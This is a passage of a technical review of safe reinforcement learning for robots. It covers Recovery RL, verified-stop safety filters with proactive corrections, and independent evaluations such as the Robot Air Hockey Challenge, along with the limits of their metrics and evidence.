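An earlier system, Recovery RL (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), combines prior knowledge with overriding but doesn't need a model from the designer. It trains a task policy only to earn reward and a separate recovery policy only to reduce the risk of a violation.

Before the robot starts its task, a safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues learns from recordings of violations to estimate the discounted probability of a violation. For navigation tasks, the researchers made these recordings by repeatedly placing the robot in a random position and steering it into the nearest obstacle. If the estimate for the task policy's chosen action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy acts instead. The recovery policy can be a network that outputs a low-risk action directly, or a planner that uses a learned model of the robot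 to predict a few steps ahead. The critic and the recovery policy both continue learning during the task.

The simulated tests were four navigation tasks and two tasks in which a gripper had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. All methods used the same basic learning algorithm, and the researchers tuned each one. The competing methods included a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian method and the safety-critic method of Srinivasan and colleagues. Every method with a critic received the same recordings, between 8,000 and 20,000 steps per task. The fixed penalty received none, so its results reflect both a different method and less information.

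The researchers measured the balance between success and safety with a single ratio:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Over ten seeds per method, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, depending on the task. However, very different results can give the same ratio. Nine successes with no violations give 10, and so do 899 successes with 89 violations. In the separate counts, Recovery RL usually succeeded about as often as the best competitor, with far fewer violations. The exception was the block task with a moving obstacle, where it was safer but succeeded less often. In both block tasks, the planner worked much better than the network.

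Thananjeyan and colleagues also let a surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, learn on the hardware. It had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using only camera images. The recordings contained 6,000 steps, 649 of which violated the constraint. Over three runs per method, Recovery RL's ratio was three times that of the next best method. It was compared only with a Lagrangian method and a learner without constraints, but the evidence is unusually relevant because all three methods learned on the real robot. The ratio excludes the staged collisions, which were acceptable because people controlled them.

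The failures show which part of the system needs improvement. In the block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already in control for at least 95% of the violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot couldn't avoid it. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy wasn't in control for any of the violations, so the critic had missed the danger every time. One possible reason is the critic's short horizon. With the discount factor and threshold used there, it would allow a collision that was certain to happen in six steps.

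The recordings were essential on the block task, though 1,000 steps worked well too. The learner also had to record the action it requested, because it rarely succeeded when it recorded the executed action instead. This happened with SAC, so recording executed actions can fail even with an off-policy algorithm.

Recovery RL does not guarantee safety. Its switching rule would protect the robot if the critic were accurate and the recovery policy could always reduce the risk, but both are learned approximations. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

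### Verified stops with earlier corrections

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a filter that guarantees safety and tries to make it intervene less. Like Kiemel and Kröger's filter, the one Thumm, Pelat and Althoff use checks each short step together with a complete stop. If the check fails, the robot falls back on the last stop that passed. A step passes only if the places the robot could reach in that time never overlap with those the obstacles could reach, allowing for measurement errors and delays.

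Each action from the policy lasts for several of these steps, so the filter may stop the robot abruptly partway through an action. To avoid this, the software can check the whole action and the stop after it before the robot starts moving. If the check fails, *proactive replacement* tries random actions until one passes. *Proactive projection* moves the target in a straight line back toward the robot's current position until the path is clear. If neither method finds an acceptable action, the robot executes a neutral one, and the verified stop still protects it.

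One study compared both corrections with a PID Lagrangian method that used the same filter and was penalized for every emergency stop. On four Safety Gym tasks, with ten seeds and two million steps each, the filter prevented all collisions. The only remaining violations were presses of the wrong buttons. The filter didn't cover these because a button can become wrong while the robot is touching it, so stopping isn't always safe. The Lagrangian method reduced these presses significantly.

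Projection greatly reduced the number of emergency stops on all four tasks. It earned slightly less reward than the filter alone but more than the Lagrangian method. Replacement helped less because the random search often failed. A simple penalty for stops was hard to set. In one task, deducting 0.01 points did not change the number of stops, while deducting 0.1 made the robot avoid stops but do worse at the task.

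In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to reach a target near a person who followed recorded movements. With the filter alone, the arm stopped in up to 7.5% of its steps at the beginning of training and in 2.5% after training. Both corrections lowered the 2.5% to about 0.25%, or from ten stops to one in a 400-step episode. Replacement didn't reduce the reward, and projection reduced it slightly. Even after extensive tuning, the Lagrangian method failed to learn a policy that both performed well and stopped rarely. These results are averages over five seeds.

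Thumm and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real six-joint Schunk arm near a person. The corrections produced smoother movements and fewer stops, but the evidence is a video demonstration with no counts.

The guarantee comes entirely from the verified stop, so the robot would still avoid collisions without the corrections or with a worse policy. The guarantee depends on prior knowledge, including how fast obstacles can move and how the robot brakes. In Safety Gym, the filter also received the exact position of every obstacle, while the policy had only distance sensors. This setup is a fair test of how well the policy learns, but it doesn't show whether filters are safer than Lagrangian methods when both have the same information.

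### Tests by outsiders

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods, and the results don't always hold in other tests. For example, Recovery RL made collisions slightly more common in the large maze where Chen and Nan tested their own guard. But Chen and Nan also had an interest in the outcome, and a method may work less well on a different task.

Competitions partly avoid this problem, because each team tries to make its own method perform as well as possible and somebody else does the scoring. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest with simulated KUKA arms. Teams could practise in an ideal simulator, but the organisers scored them in a modified one with lost observations, disturbances and an inaccurate robot model.

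A team received penalty points for every episode in which its arm broke a limit: three for the hand's position, two for a joint's position and one for a joint's speed. Slow computation also added points. A policy with at most 500 points in 1,000 episodes counted as deployable, so a policy could let the hand leave its permitted area in one episode out of six and still qualify.

The winner of the first stage mostly imitated movements from an optimal controller, and a team that relied on reinforcement learning came second. Teams that used more engineered components, such as formulas that convert hand positions into joint angles, kept to the limits better. Policies that had learned the limits from penalties could stay within them in familiar situations but fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. The teams differed in much more than their safety method, so these observations don't isolate its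 effect.

The organisers then ran the top three teams' systems on real arms. They had to add another safety layer and adjust the systems by hand, and every team performed considerably worse than in simulation. The robots played complete games, but the organisers had helped so much that they based the final ranking on the simulated matches alone.
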